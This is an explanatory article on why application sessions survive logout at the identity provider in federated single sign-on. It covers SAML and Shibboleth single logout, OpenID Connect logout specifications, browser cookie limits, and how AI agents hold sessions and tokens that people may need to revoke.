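# Why application sessions outlive logout at the identity provider in federated single sign-on

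## How one login creates several sessions

Single sign-on lets a person log in once, at one service, and then use many others without entering a password again. The service that checks the password is the identity provider. Employers and universities run identity providers for their staff and students, and companies such as Google and Facebook run them for any site with a "log in with" button. The services the person then uses, such as a payroll system, a code repository or a shared calendar, are applications. This kind of sign-on is federated, meaning that the application never receives the password and instead accepts a statement from the identity provider about who the person is.

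Most federated logins use one of two standards, SAML or OpenID Connect. SAML, the older of the two, is still common in universities and large organisations. OpenID Connect is built on OAuth 2.0, a framework for giving programs limited access to web services.

Logging out is less well understood than logging in. Jones and Allen (2018) pointed out in *What Does Logout Mean?* that OpenID Connect alone had three separate specifications for logging out, and that the word covers operations with quite different effects. The difficulty begins at login. Logging in at the identity provider starts a session there, which is a period during which a service treats the browser as signed in. Each application then starts its own session, and the login does nothing to make them end together. This is a familiar risk for people who use shared computers. It also affects anyone who wants to stop an AI agent, an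 AI system that carries out tasks in other services, because they may have to end several sessions in systems run by different companies.

### One login, step by step

OpenID Connect allows several variants of the login. The most common is the authorization code flow, which Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, define in detail. Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018), in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, give a plainer account of what the browser does. For an employee who opens an expenses application in the morning, it goes like this:

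1. The employee clicks "log in". The application answers with a redirect, an instruction that sends the browser to the identity provider. The address includes the application's identifier, the information it wants, and the place to which the browser should return.
2. The identity provider checks whether the browser already holds its cookie. A cookie is a short piece of text that a site stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with every later request to that site. If there is no cookie, the identity provider asks for a password and perhaps a second factor, then sets one. This cookie marks the identity-provider session. If the cookie is already there, the identity provider may ask nothing at all.
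3. The identity provider asks the employee to agree to share information with the application, unless the employee or an administrator has agreed before.
4. The identity provider redirects the browser back to the application, with a short string, the authorization code, in the address.
5. The application's server now contacts the identity provider's server directly, without the browser, and exchanges the code for an ID token and an access token. Sometimes it gets a refresh token as well, with which it can obtain new access tokens later.
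6. The application checks the ID token, reads the account identifier in it, and sets a cookie of its own in the browser. This cookie marks the application session.

The ID token is the identity provider's statement about the login. Its fields give the issuer, the account (`sub`), the application that may use it, the time of issue and an expiry time (`exp`). It can also carry `auth_time`, which records when the person last actually logged in. The application must check, among other things, that the token comes from the expected issuer, is meant only for this application and has not expired. A program uses the access token to call an API, for example to fetch the employee's name and e-mail address.

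After the sixth step, the browser sends the application's cookie with each request, and the application recognises it without the identity provider's help. Ghasemisharif and colleagues explain that the cookie exists to avoid running the whole protocol for every request, and that the application need not contact the identity provider again while the cookie remains valid. *IDP versus RP session*, by the developers of the open-source identity provider Janssen, likewise explains that an application redirects to the identity provider only when it cannot find its own local cookie. If the employee's session at the identity provider ended one minute after the login, nothing in these six steps would inform the expenses application.

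An application can check whether a person is still signed in at the identity provider. Sakimura and colleagues define a request parameter, `prompt=none`, that stops the identity provider from showing a login page. If the person is no longer signed in, the application gets back an error such as `login_required`. An application that sent this request every few minutes would soon detect a logout, but each application decides whether to do so.

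### What the ID token's expiry time limits

An ID token's expiry time governs only the sixth step, when the application decides whether to accept the token. Developers who read an ID token for the first time often mistake this time for the length of the session. In the sample token that Sakimura and colleagues print, the expiry time is 1,000 seconds, or a little under 17 minutes, after the time of issue, but the person's access does not end then.

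The misreading was common enough that the OpenID working group changed the text. Michael Jones, an editor of the standard, opened an issue titled *Clarify meaning of exp claim in ID Token* after several people asked for an explanation. The original sentence barred an application from accepting the token "for processing" after the expiry time, which could be read as barring any later use. Jones wrote that the intended meaning was that nobody could use an expired token to establish a session. Some readers had wrongly concluded that the field also limited how long the session lasted. Jones proposed narrowing the sentence to authentication, and a colleague suggested stating explicitly that the field has nothing to do with session lifetime.

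Both changes are in the current text of December 2023, which the International Telecommunication Union republished as its own recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025). The working group treated the changes as corrections to the wording, since the rule had always been the same. The standard's provision on old ID tokens also fits this reading. An application can send an old ID token back to the identity provider as a hint about whose session it means, and the identity provider should accept the hint even after the token has expired, provided the session is current or recent.

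An application could end its session when the token expires, but applications rarely do. With the sample token, this would send the browser back to the identity provider about every 17 minutes, and a logout there would take effect at the application within that time.

### Two sessions and a silent way back in

The most explicit official account of the two sessions is SP 800-63C-4 (2025), the federation volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The identity provider must have a live session with the person before it issues an "assertion", NIST's general word for an ID token or its SAML equivalent. An application session therefore cannot begin without the identity-provider session, but it can continue without it.

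NIST states that the application manages its sessions separately from those at the identity provider, that in most cases the application session will far outlive the assertion, and that ending the identity-provider session "will not necessarily terminate" sessions at applications. *Session Management* explains that the federation protocol does not connect session management at the two ends. Sessions at different applications are also independent of one another. The identity provider and the application "may" tell each other when a session ends, if their protocol allows it. NIST uses "may" for a permission, not a requirement, so an application that never receives word of a logout breaks no rule on this point. Every session has one timeout for inactivity and another for total length, and without a logout message these determine when the application session ends.

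One argument for keeping the application and the identity provider loosely connected is privacy. Each federated login shows the identity provider which application the person is using, and NIST warns in *Common Federation Requirements* that the provider could use this to build a profile of the person's activity. An application that checked in with the provider every few minutes would add to that record.

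The separation also allows silent re-login, which surprises people who log out of one application. Suppose the employee clicks "log out" in the expenses application and opens it again a minute later. The application finds no cookie and redirects the browser to the identity provider. The identity provider finds its own cookie and sends the browser back with a new code, without prompting for a login. The application exchanges the code and sets a new cookie, and the employee is logged in again. The browser follows the redirects automatically, whether a person or an AI agent is controlling it.

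For this reason, Stanford University's IT department advises its developers against offering a logout button. Its guide *How to Log Out From a SAML Application* describes a user who selects "logout", opens a new window and goes directly back in. As a remedy, it offers forced authentication, which makes the identity provider ask for the password again even though its session is still active. OpenID Connect's `prompt=login` does the same, and its milder `max_age` lets an application require a login no more than, say, 30 minutes old. Stanford warns that forced authentication may annoy users, since people adopted single sign-on to type fewer passwords.

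Forced authentication also works only if the user has to do something to log in. Stanford University notes that where a long-lived certificate on the device replaces the password, a user who logs out can be logged straight back in on returning, so "for all practical purposes" users never log out.

### Five acts under one name

The phrases "cut off access" and "log out" can refer to at least five different acts.

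| Act | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Logout at one application | That application's session | The identity-provider session and all other application sessions |
| Logout at the identity provider | The identity-provider session | Every application session already open |
| Single logout | The identity-provider session and, if all goes well, every application session that began from it | Sessions at applications that the logout does not reach; in some systems, tokens |
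| Revoking tokens | The access tokens or refresh tokens in question | Browser sessions that rest on cookies |
| Disabling the account | The ability to log in again at the identity provider | Open application sessions and unexpired tokens, until something else ends them |

People tend to expect single logout, but logging out of one application can leave them logged in to others. Stanford gives the example of Jane, who logs in to application A and then to application B, returns to A, logs out, and leaves her computer, believing she has logged out everywhere. Eve sits down at the same computer and has Jane's access to B, which might be the payroll system. Application A can delete its own session and send the browser to the identity provider to end the session there, but it can't delete B's session. Closing the browser usually helps, but some browsers can restore sessions when they reopen.

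Tokens are separate from browser sessions, because a program that holds a token doesn't need the browser. NIST warns that access and refresh tokens could remain valid long after the session has ended and the person has left, so it forbids applications to treat a token alone as a sign that anyone is present. Jones and Allen note that logout mechanisms differ in whether they also revoke tokens. In the identity vendor Transmit Security's product, refresh tokens stop working once the identity-provider session ends, but access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. If an access token lasted 3,600 seconds, like the sample in the OpenID Connect standard, a program could keep working under Transmit Security's design for up to an hour after logout.

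Disabling an account, by itself, changes only a record at the identity provider. NIST recommends that the identity provider send applications a signal when it terminates an account, and requires the signal where the two sides share a provisioning API, a direct connection for creating and removing accounts. Subject to the agreement between the two sides, NIST also requires the identity provider to notify the application, and to give the reason, when it terminates an account over suspicious or fraudulent activity. An application that first receives a user's information at login, and gets no signals afterwards, can accumulate accounts whose owners left long ago. As a fallback, NIST suggests a time limit on inactivity, such as 120 days without a visit for an application that people open weekly. This limit cleans up dormant accounts but does little about a session that somebody is still using.

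The right action depends on why access has to end. Jones and Allen list the user's own choice, a timeout on either side, signs that an account is compromised, and account closure as reasons. Someone going to lunch may want to log out of one application and stay logged in to the rest. After credentials are stolen, an administrator needs to take most of the actions in the table at once.

### How an AI agent holds federated access

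Identity systems were designed for people. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, argues that one of these systems' assumptions, "authenticate once, trust for the session", fails for agents whose behaviour and security context change rapidly. How much that matters when someone wants to stop an agent depends on which credentials the agent holds. Three kinds are common, and a single agent may use all of them.

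An agent may use a browser and rely on its cookies. The cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a remote computer and keeps its cookies separate from those on the user's device. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user signs in to a site through a secure form, the sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and a task can continue after the user has switched off their own computer. Logging out on a laptop therefore doesn't remove the cookies in the cloud browser.

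The built-in browser in Anthropic's desktop product can import cookies from the person's own browser, site by site. Banking, e-mail and single sign-on sites are unchecked by default, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. If the person keeps that default, the agent can receive an application's cookie without the identity provider's. The agent then has an open session but can't silently sign in again once that session ends. If the person later logs out of the application in the original browser, the imported cookie keeps working unless the application invalidates the session on its server as well as deleting the original cookie.

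Anthropic also offers Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets the agent work in the person's own browser, using accounts that are already signed in. The agent and the person share one session, so ending it signs out both.

Delegated tokens are the second form. The person approves a request once, and the agent receives an access token and often a refresh token, sometimes with offline access, which lets it keep using refresh tokens when the person is no longer there. The IETF draft *AI-Auth* (2026) requires an agent acting on a user's behalf to have that user's delegation, and calls for the audit trail to record it. However, South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that services often log an agent's API call as if the user had made it. South wants to replace this impersonation with true delegation, in which the credential names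 both the user and the agent. An administrator who can tell the two apart would also have a better chance of removing the agent's access without disturbing the user's. True delegation does not help with agents that operate web pages through a browser, which, as South notes, bypass authorization controls built for APIs.

Finally, an agent may have its own account, with its own credentials and permissions, as an employee does. An administrator can disable this account without affecting any person's account. South argues that when an agent is retired or compromised, the organisation must delete its identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system, because revoking its current credentials is not enough. The reasoning resembles Stanford's point about certificates, since an agent that keeps its account and a means of logging in can start new sessions as fast as anyone ends the old ones.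 South would send the deletion through SCIM, a protocol for creating and removing accounts across applications, but the extension that covers agents is still experimental, and an application that does not support it would not receive the deletion.

### Four questions about any way of ending access

Engineers have built many mechanisms for ending a user's sessions together, including SAML single logout and OpenID Connect's front-channel and back-channel logout. Vendors describe these mechanisms in similar words, but the answers to four questions distinguish them.

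A mechanism for ending access may end the identity-provider session, some or all application sessions, refresh tokens, access tokens, or the account. It may take effect within seconds, when an access token expires, or when the application's own timeout runs out.

Ending these sessions requires the cooperation of the connected applications. NHS login's *Session management* describes an extreme case, in which the identity provider for health services in England supports neither session management nor logout for its users and leaves both to the connected services. Elsewhere, the identity provider sends a logout message, but each application still has to act on it.

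An application may be offline when the logout message is sent, and Janssen's developers point out that someone must then send it again. If nobody records which applications confirmed the logout, an administrator cannot tell whether a session was closed or the application never received the message.

Plain logout at the identity provider immediately ends one session and does not need any application to cooperate. It does not report failures at the applications, because it does not try to reach them.

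## SAML single logout in university federations

SAML single logout is meant to end the application sessions that plain logout leaves open. When a user logs out, the identity provider sends each application a request to end its session. OASIS (2005), the consortium that publishes SAML, included single logout in version 2.0 of the standard to end all the sessions that depend on one identity provider "near-simultaneously".

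Universities had good reason to want single logout, because their students often log in on shared computers. Many universities run Shibboleth, an open-source implementation of SAML. Its developers were arguing about single logout on a public mailing list in 2006, and they now advise administrators not to rely on it.

### The messages

Suppose a student has logged in to a course-registration system, a library catalogue, a course website and a printing account, all through the university's identity provider, and then clicks "log out" in the library catalogue. OASIS lays down what happens next in its single logout profile, the rules for using the messages on the web:

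1. The library catalogue sends the identity provider a `LogoutRequest`. It contains a `NameID`, the identifier by which the two services know the student, and at least one `SessionIndex`, a label that the identity provider gave to this particular session at login.
2. The identity provider verifies the sender and works out which other applications the student entered during the same session.
3. It sends each of those applications a `LogoutRequest` of its own.
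4. Each application ends the student's session and returns a `LogoutResponse` with a status code.
5. The identity provider ends its own session and sends a `LogoutResponse` to the library catalogue.

A logout can also begin at the identity provider, which then starts at step 2 and has nobody to answer at the end.

The `SessionIndex` in a logout request determines which of a student's sessions an application ends. The identity provider may omit it, in which case the application must end every session the student has there, including one on a phone. An administrator would want this for a stolen account. OASIS also provided for a logout request that arrives before the assertion from a login still in progress. The identity provider puts an expiry time on the request, and until then the application must apply the logout to any matching login assertion that arrives later.

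SAML requires an application that receives a valid logout request to end the session. It only recommends that the identity provider send these requests and keep trying the remaining applications after some attempts have failed.

Developers can easily misread the final logout response because its status has two levels. A top-level `Success` means only that the identity provider has ended its own session. If any application failed to confirm logout, the identity provider must add the second-level code `PartialLogout`. A library catalogue that checks only the top level can therefore tell a student that logout is complete while the student is still logged in to a printing account.

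`PartialLogout` does not name the application that failed, either. Shibboleth's *SLOIssues*, which collects the difficulties of single logout, notes that the application showing the final page has almost no information to work with and can sensibly do little except tell the user to close the browser. Closing the browser may not work either if it restores sessions.

### Through the browser or between servers

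The identity provider can deliver its requests through the front channel, usually by redirecting the browser to an application with the `LogoutRequest` in the URL. The application ends its session and sends the browser back with the `LogoutResponse`, and the identity provider moves on to the next application. The browser sends each application's cookie when it visits, so the application can read and delete it.

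The alternative is the back channel, for which SAML uses SOAP, a protocol for exchanging XML messages between servers. The identity provider's server contacts the application's server directly, without going through the browser, and receives the response over the same connection.

OASIS recommended that an application start a logout through the browser whenever the user is present, because some applications keep session state only in a cookie. If an application starts the logout over SOAP instead, the identity provider has no browser to redirect, so it has to send logout requests to all the other applications over SOAP too.

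Shibboleth's developers saw problems with both routes a year after the standard appeared. Fox (2006) raised them in *F2F and SLO*, a message to the developers' mailing list before a meeting. Many applications used Shibboleth only to log users in and then ran their own sessions, often using only cookies, and a "backdoor" message could not reach those sessions. Fox also objected that, because the last `LogoutResponse` goes to the application, the browser finishes there, "entirely the wrong place" for people who had logged in on a university page and expected a similar page to tell them they were logged out.

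Scott Cantor of Ohio State University replied the same day in *RE: F2F and SLO* (Cantor, 2006). He agreed about the cookies and added that logout by an administrator would not work for these applications, because it always uses the back channel. Redirects depended just as much on the applications, he wrote, because one that failed to send the browser back would strand the user and more or less break the whole logout.

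Cantor expected the closing page to belong to something central to the federation, the group of institutions and services that accept one another's logins. Fox objected that students at the University of Washington wouldn't know their federation "from the man in the moon". Morgan (2006), replying under the same subject line, quoted Fox and added that universities tended to put the identity provider at the centre, while a group of financial companies might centre on a shared entry site.

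A week later Fox had given up on redirects. Fox (2006) wrote in *logout* that the path was "so tenuous and fragile" that nobody believed it would reliably complete. Fox proposed sending the logout by SOAP to the Shibboleth software on the application's server and having the application check with that software, at every request, whether the user had logged out. This solves the cookie problem because the application rejects the cookie at the next click, even though it stays in the browser, but it requires changing every application.

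### Sessions that survive

Shibboleth's service-provider module, which handles SAML on the application's web server, keeps a session for each logged-in user, and the application often keeps its own. When a logout request arrives, the module ends its own session, notifies the application and answers the identity provider, as Shibboleth's *SAML 2.0 SingleLogoutService* explains. The notification works only if an administrator has configured it and a developer has written the code to receive it. Without both, the application's session can continue after the module has reported a successful logout.

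Suoranta, Tontti and colleagues tested commonly used services in the Finnish universities' federation for *Logout in Single Sign-on Systems* (2013). None of the services achieved single logout, and the tests found such mismatches in both directions. Logging out of Oodi, which held course grades and exam registrations, ended the application's session but not the module's, which lasted up to eight hours, so the next person at the computer could get back in without logging in. In the library portal Nelli, the module's session ended but one of the portal's own cookies stayed, with the same result. Aalto University's wiki told the user "You have been successfully logged out" after starting a SAML logout that the identity provider could not process.

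Suoranta and colleagues call such an outcome partial logout, a term they use more broadly than SAML does to include sessions that the SAML software has no record of. Shibboleth's identity provider did not yet support full single logout when they ran the tests, which explains the wiki's result. The cause was different for Oodi and Nelli, which failed to end sessions on their own servers.

Shibboleth's developers offer application developers two remedies. An application can give up its own sessions and rely on the module's, or it can index its sessions by the module's session identifier and provide a script that ends the right one on request, without needing the user's cookie. Shibboleth's developers say many application developers have been unwilling to do this work.

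An application that doesn't answer at all can do more damage, because it can stop the logout from reaching other applications. Suppose the student logs out at the identity provider, which is set to redirect the browser to the registration system, the library catalogue, the course website and the printing account, in that order. The first two end their sessions and send the browser back. The course website is down, so the browser stops at an error page and never returns to the identity provider. The printing account therefore receives no logout request.

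The course website and the printing account therefore keep their sessions. The identity provider also keeps its session if it follows the order OASIS recommends and contacts the applications before ending its own session. Anyone at the computer can then get back in to the registration system and the library catalogue through silent re-login, even though the logout ended those sessions.

The outcome depends on how logout requests travel and when the identity provider ends its own session. The table assumes that every application that receives a request can carry it out.

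| Delivery | Sessions that end | Sessions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects, identity provider's session last | Registration, library | Course website, printing, identity provider |
| Redirects, identity provider's session first | Registration, library, identity provider | Course website, printing |
| A separate hidden frame for each application | Registration, library, printing, identity provider | Course website |
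| SOAP | Registration, library, printing, identity provider | Course website |

Other SAML products have the same weakness. Ping Identity's *Single logout*, the documentation for the commercial product PingFederate, warns that an error at one site may prevent other sites from receiving their logout requests. If that happens, the user sees an error message.

SOAP does well in the table, but it can't delete a cookie from the student's browser. If the printing application keeps its session records on its server, it can find and delete the right one, provided it has indexed them by a value in the logout request. If the whole session is in the student's cookie, the server has nothing to delete. An administrator can't solve this with redirects, because they would send the administrator's own browser to the applications, and that browser doesn't hold the student's cookies.

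The identity provider also has to keep a record of every application the student visited. In a 2009 discussion on the Shibboleth list, Peter Schober suggested that a stable identifier for each user would remove the need for this. Cantor (2009), in *RE: Steps towards SLO*, replied that it would not, because an identity provider that has lost a session no longer has a record of which applications to notify, and it would not notify every application in the federation. If the identity-provider session times out at noon and the application sessions run until evening, a logout in the afternoon reaches none of the applications.

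Shibboleth's identity provider receives no information about how long an application's session will last, so it can only keep each application's entry for an estimated time. The default was two hours, according to Dysli-Metref's *SAML Single Logout* (2016), a set of slides from the Swiss academic network SWITCH. A session like Oodi's, which could last up to eight hours, could outlast its entry by up to six.

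The list also has a privacy drawback. Suoranta and colleagues suggested having applications check with the identity provider at intervals whether the user's session still existed. The identity provider would then need no list, and an application that had been offline could detect the logout when it came back. However, the checks would add load, and Suoranta and colleagues thought the change would take Shibboleth outside the SAML 2.0 standard.

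### Shibboleth's logout today

Shibboleth added logout slowly. Version 2.4 of the identity provider accepted logout requests but ended only its own session, without contacting other applications. It usually returned success with a "partial" code, and returned full success only when the user had visited no other application. Shibboleth's developers claimed only the modest benefit that someone who found the computer unattended could get into just the applications the user had already opened. Version 3.2 began passing logouts on to other applications.

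The current version still does this, but Shibboleth's *LogoutConfiguration* describes single logout as a "best-effort" attempt that administrators should not treat as a security feature, and says it "has no future." Common browser settings, including some recommended ones, can stop it from working altogether.

When a user opens the logout page, the identity provider ends its own session immediately. It then lists the applications the user has visited and offers to log the user out of those too. A user who declines sees a warning that some sessions may still be active. If the user accepts, the page loads a hidden frame for each application, each carrying one logout request. An application that doesn't respond holds up only its own frame, instead of breaking a chain of redirects. But many websites block other sites from displaying them in frames, to protect against attacks, and the logout exchange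 with those websites generally fails.

The page can show a green tick or a red cross beside each application. The developers expect many of these marks, both ticks and crosses, to be wrong and recommend hiding them. They also believe hiding the marks is the way to make the page accessible to people with disabilities. With the marks hidden, the user may have no indication of which sessions ended.

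Whether logout at the identity provider ends application sessions depends partly on settings. The setting that keeps a list of visited applications is off by default. New installations turn it on, but an older installation may have no list to work from. An application must publish an address for logout requests in its metadata, the file that describes it to the federation. The identity provider also expects applications to sign their messages, and some don't.

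Fox's complaint about the closing page eventually led to a change in the standard. Cantor and Chad La Joie edited OASIS's *SAML V2.0 Asynchronous Single Logout Profile Extension Version 1.0* (2012), which lets an application mark its logout request as needing no reply. The identity provider must then show the user the result itself and must not send a `LogoutResponse`. The student who clicked "log out" in the library catalogue ends up on a university page, as Fox wanted, but the catalogue receives no report of whether the logout worked elsewhere.

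Service-provider modules from version 2.5.0 on mark their requests this way by default, according to the notes for version 2.4 of the identity provider. Shibboleth's *SAML2 LogoutInitiator* also describes advanced settings that most installations don't need, and the option is off by default there. With either setting, the module removes its own session if it can, even when it fails to send the request.

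### An end time set at login

SAML can also limit an application's session without any logout message. When the identity provider confirms a user's identity, it can include a time called `SessionNotOnOrAfter`. If a student logs in to the course website at nine and the time is set to one o'clock, the website should discard the session at one unless the student has logged in again through the identity provider.

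Some developers wrongly thought that this attribute did not limit the application session, the opposite of the mistake about the ID token's expiry time. In *Potential Errata*, a 2009 OASIS message, Rob Philpott of the security company RSA described colleagues who believed that the attribute applied only to the session at the identity provider. The attribute's definition suggested that reading because it described the session as being between the user and "the SAML authority". Philpott believed the attribute was intended to stop applications from keeping a session beyond the stated time.

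OASIS changed the definition in its approved errata. The attribute now sets an upper bound on sessions derived from the assertion, and each profile defines the details. The web login profile says that the application "should" discard the session, which is weaker than "must".

This limit works without the identity provider keeping a record of the session or the application being online at the right moment. However, the identity provider sets the time at login and can't bring it forward. If someone steals the student's session at ten, the course website may accept it until one. If the website ignores the limit, the identity provider receives no report. A counterpart has since been proposed for OpenID Connect.

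### Whether to log people out of everything

Some universities have decided against single logout for reasons that better software would not remove. The University of Illinois calls its rule "single sign-in and multiple sign-out". Under its guide *Shibboleth, How to configure Shibboleth logout behavior*, logging out of an application ends that application's session and the identity-provider session but leaves sessions in other applications open. The main reason is that people could lose unsaved work in other browser tabs. The university also says that single logout is hard to implement and that some services, including cloud services, won't end their sessions when a logout begins elsewhere.

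Illinois also rejects logging out of the application alone, because the user could then be silently logged back in without entering a password. Under its rule, a student who logs out of the library catalogue has to enter a password to get back in, while a half-finished form in the registration system stays open.

Shibboleth's developers give an example that supports the concern about lost work. A student choosing courses in the registration system looks something up in the library, then clicks "log out" there out of habit. If the button triggers single logout, the registration session ends too. The student could not have known this, because the same words on another site end only one session. A common logo on every button might help, but outside companies sell to many universities and are unlikely to design a button for each. For the same reason, some organisations don't want outside applications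 to start a logout at all.

The same developers, however, list a rule like Illinois's as a "non-solution". They write that an application that follows it is "looking out only for themselves" at the expense of every other application's security. This objection is valid on shared computers, where the next person can use any session still open. It is much weaker on the student's own laptop, where losing the form is the more likely harm.

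The identity provider usually doesn't know which kind of computer the user is on. Suoranta and colleagues proposed asking at login, as Microsoft's Outlook web application did, and using the answer to choose between single logout and logout from one application. They cite an earlier usability study in which students in particular expected single logout, while university staff said their sessions had no clear beginning or end. Bush writes in workshop notes titled *UX of no Logout in Single Sign On* that users of public computers expect a logout and may not know that they should close the browser.

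Federations have found it hard to settle on one policy. Participants in a working call at Internet2, the American research and education network, agreed that identity providers should support logout in some form, because most applications insist on showing a logout link. There was no support for prescribing whether the identity provider should end only its own session or try to end all of them, and an application should expect to lose control of the page either way. But participants insisted that an identity provider must return an error if it publishes a logout address and leaves its own session running. A student who moves between two universities may therefore find that the same logout button in the same outside application has different effects.

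The objection about unsaved work doesn't apply when someone has stolen the account, because the logout is meant to interrupt whoever is using it. The 2005 OASIS standard lists compromised credentials among the reasons for an identity provider to start a logout, and defines a code for a logout ordered by an administrator. But the administrator can't send the logout requests through the thief's browser, so they have to go by the back channel, which the Internet2 group did not think worth including in its recommendations.

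Shibboleth gives administrators little help in ending a user's application sessions. In the service-provider module's ordinary logout function, only the user who owns a session can start the logout, according to Shibboleth's *LogoutInitiator*. An administrator can end a user's session at the identity provider, but this does not end the application sessions, and *LogoutConfiguration* states that nothing more will ever be practical. The administrator then has to end the remaining sessions in each application separately or wait for them to expire.

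## OpenID Connect front-channel logout in the browser

OpenID Connect also sends logout messages through the browser, using three specifications that became final on 12 September 2022. RP-Initiated Logout lets an application, which OpenID Connect calls a relying party (RP), ask the identity provider to log the user out. The other two let the remaining applications detect the logout. In Front-Channel Logout, the identity provider's logout page loads a hidden frame (a web page inside another web page) from each application. In Session Management, each application's page keeps checking whether the user's login at the identity provider has changed.

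An identity provider can support any combination of the three. All three depend on the user's browser, and the second and third also need cookies that some browsers now block.

### Asking the identity provider to log out

Suppose an employee has logged in to an expenses application, a payroll system and a calendar through the same identity provider, and clicks "log out" in the expenses application. Jones, de Medeiros and colleagues (2022), in *OpenID Connect RP-Initiated Logout 1.0*, set out what follows:

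1. The expenses application redirects the browser to the identity provider's logout endpoint, an address that the provider publishes as `end_session_endpoint`. The request should include the employee's ID token as `id_token_hint`, to indicate who is logging out. It can also give an address for the browser's return, `post_logout_redirect_uri`.
2. The identity provider should ask the employee whether to log out there too. It must ask if the ID token is missing or doesn't match the current session or user.
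3. If the employee says yes, the identity provider must end its session. It also notifies the applications where the employee is logged in, including the expenses application, by whichever method each one has registered.
4. The identity provider sends the browser back to the expenses application, but only if the return address exactly matches one that the application registered in advance.

The question in the second step protects against a nuisance attack, in which a hostile website sends its visitors' browsers to the logout endpoint. It also lets people on a shared computer log out completely. Jones and colleagues note that someone who clicks "log out" at a kiosk may expect this.

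If the employee says no, the expenses application receives no logout message, so it has to decide whether to end its own session before redirecting the browser. Jones and colleagues leave the choice to the application and acknowledge that some ways of notifying it are "unreliable". Ending the session first is safer, because the employee has already asked to leave that application.

The logout request can go wrong before the identity provider contacts any other applications. If an application sends it as a form submission (POST) instead of an ordinary redirect (GET), Chrome's default cookie setting can keep the identity provider from receiving its own session cookie, as a developer pointed out in *Mention of POST requests and SameSite cookie attributes (RP Initiated Logout)*, an issue filed with the OpenID working group.

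### One hidden frame for each application

Jones (2022), in *OpenID Connect Front-Channel Logout 1.0*, defines the page that the identity provider shows next. ISO/IEC (2024) also published this specification as an international standard. Each application registers a logout address, `frontchannel_logout_uri`, on the same domain as one of the addresses it uses for login. The identity provider keeps track of the applications the user has entered, sometimes in a "visited sites" cookie, and builds a page with one frame for each. For the employee's three applications, the page could look like this:

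```html
<p>Logging you out of your applications...</p>

<iframe hidden src="https://expenses.example.com/logout
  ?iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.com&sid=08a5019c"></iframe>

<iframe hidden src="https://payroll.example.net/logout
  ?iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.com&sid=08a5019c"></iframe>

<iframe hidden src="https://calendar.example.org/logout
  ?iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.com&sid=08a5019c"></iframe>
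```

The line breaks inside the addresses are only for readability. The parameter `iss` identifies the identity provider, here `login.example.com`, and `sid` identifies the session. The identity provider must send both or neither, and an application that needs them can say so when it registers. If the employee is also logged in on a phone, that session has a different `sid`, so the application can tell which of the two to end. The application may ignore a request whose values don't match a current or recent session. A real `sid` should be long and random enough that an attacker can't guess it.

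When the browser loads a frame, the application is supposed to clear all session data, including cookies and anything in local storage, a larger store that the browser keeps for each site. It should also tell the browser not to cache the response, because the browser might otherwise reuse the saved page at the next logout without contacting the application. If the application is itself an identity provider for other services, it can pass the logout on to them by putting further frames inside its own.

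The frames load in parallel, as on Shibboleth's logout page, so one failed application doesn't block the rest. *OpenID Connect Logout*, a 2017 explainer, describes this as making logout faster and therefore less fragile.

### Checking for a change every few seconds

With Session Management, the application finds out about a logout by checking for itself. *OpenID Connect Session Management 1.0* (de Medeiros, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) adds a value called `session_state` to the response that the application receives at login. The identity provider calculates this value as a cryptographic hash of the application's identifier and web address, the state of the user's login in that browser, and a random value. The hash changes if any of these inputs changes.

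The application's page then loads two invisible frames, one from the application and one from the identity provider. The application's frame passes the `session_state` to the identity provider's frame at regular intervals (every five seconds in the sample code). The identity provider's frame repeats the calculation with the login state now stored in the browser and sends back `unchanged` if the results match or `changed` if they don't.

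A `changed` response doesn't always mean a logout, so the application follows it with a silent login request (`prompt=none`). If it receives an ID token for the same user, it stores the new `session_state` and keeps the user logged in. If it receives no token, or one for a different user, it logs the original user out.

The application could send `prompt=none` every five seconds instead, but each request would use the network, which de Medeiros and colleagues wanted to avoid on mobile devices. The privacy objection to frequent check-ins was that they add to the identity provider's record of what the employee is doing. These checks add little to that record because the frames exchange their messages inside the browser. However, the checks run only while the application's page is open, so if the employee has closed the payroll tab, payroll can't detect the logout until somebody opens it again.

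### Why the frame needs a cookie

Both methods need a third-party cookie, which is a cookie from a site other than the one in the browser's address bar. On the logout page, the address bar shows the identity provider, so payroll's cookie is third-party. Under Session Management, the user is on payroll's page, and the third-party cookie is the identity provider's.

If the browser loads payroll's logout frame without sending payroll's cookie, the request looks like one from someone who never logged in, so payroll finds no session to end. When the employee, or the next person at the computer, opens payroll directly, the cookie is first-party again, so the browser sends it and payroll shows the employee's account.

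An application could avoid the problem by storing its sessions on a server and finding the right one by `sid`, but that would remove much of the method's appeal to developers. A participant in the working group issue *Front-channel logout that doesn't rely on cookies* explained that developers choose front-channel logout because a simple page that deletes cookies is enough. Without the cookie, an application needs a record of sessions, or of cancelled sessions, that all its servers can check.

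The developer who opened the issue proposed putting a signed logout token in the frame's address, like the one back-channel logout uses. The token would also stop hostile websites from logging people out by loading the frames themselves. The working group considered the proposal an entirely new logout mechanism and put it on hold in April 2020.

A cookie's `SameSite` attribute, which controls when the browser sends it from another site's page, can also keep it out of the logout frame. According to *Third-party cookies* in MDN's web developer reference, Chrome and related browsers treat a cookie without this attribute as `Lax`, so they send it when the user follows a link to the site but not when another site loads the site in a frame. To receive its cookie in the logout frame, an application has to set `SameSite=None` together with `Secure`, which limits the cookie to encrypted connections.

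`SameSite=None` weakens security because it lets a hostile page make the browser send requests to the application with the user's cookie attached. A participant in the working group's discussion described limiting this risk by requiring two cookies for every request. The main cookie stays `Lax`. The second, which is useless alone, uses `SameSite=None` so that the logout frame can delete it and end the session. This works only if the browser lets the frame access the second cookie.

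### What Safari, Firefox and Chrome do in 2026

Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since version 13.1, which Apple released in March 2020. *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, by the developers of Safari's browser engine, WebKit, describes Safari as the first mainstream browser to do so. Their policy still allows only two exceptions, a temporary fix for pop-up windows and the Storage Access API, which lets embedded content ask the user for access to its cookies.

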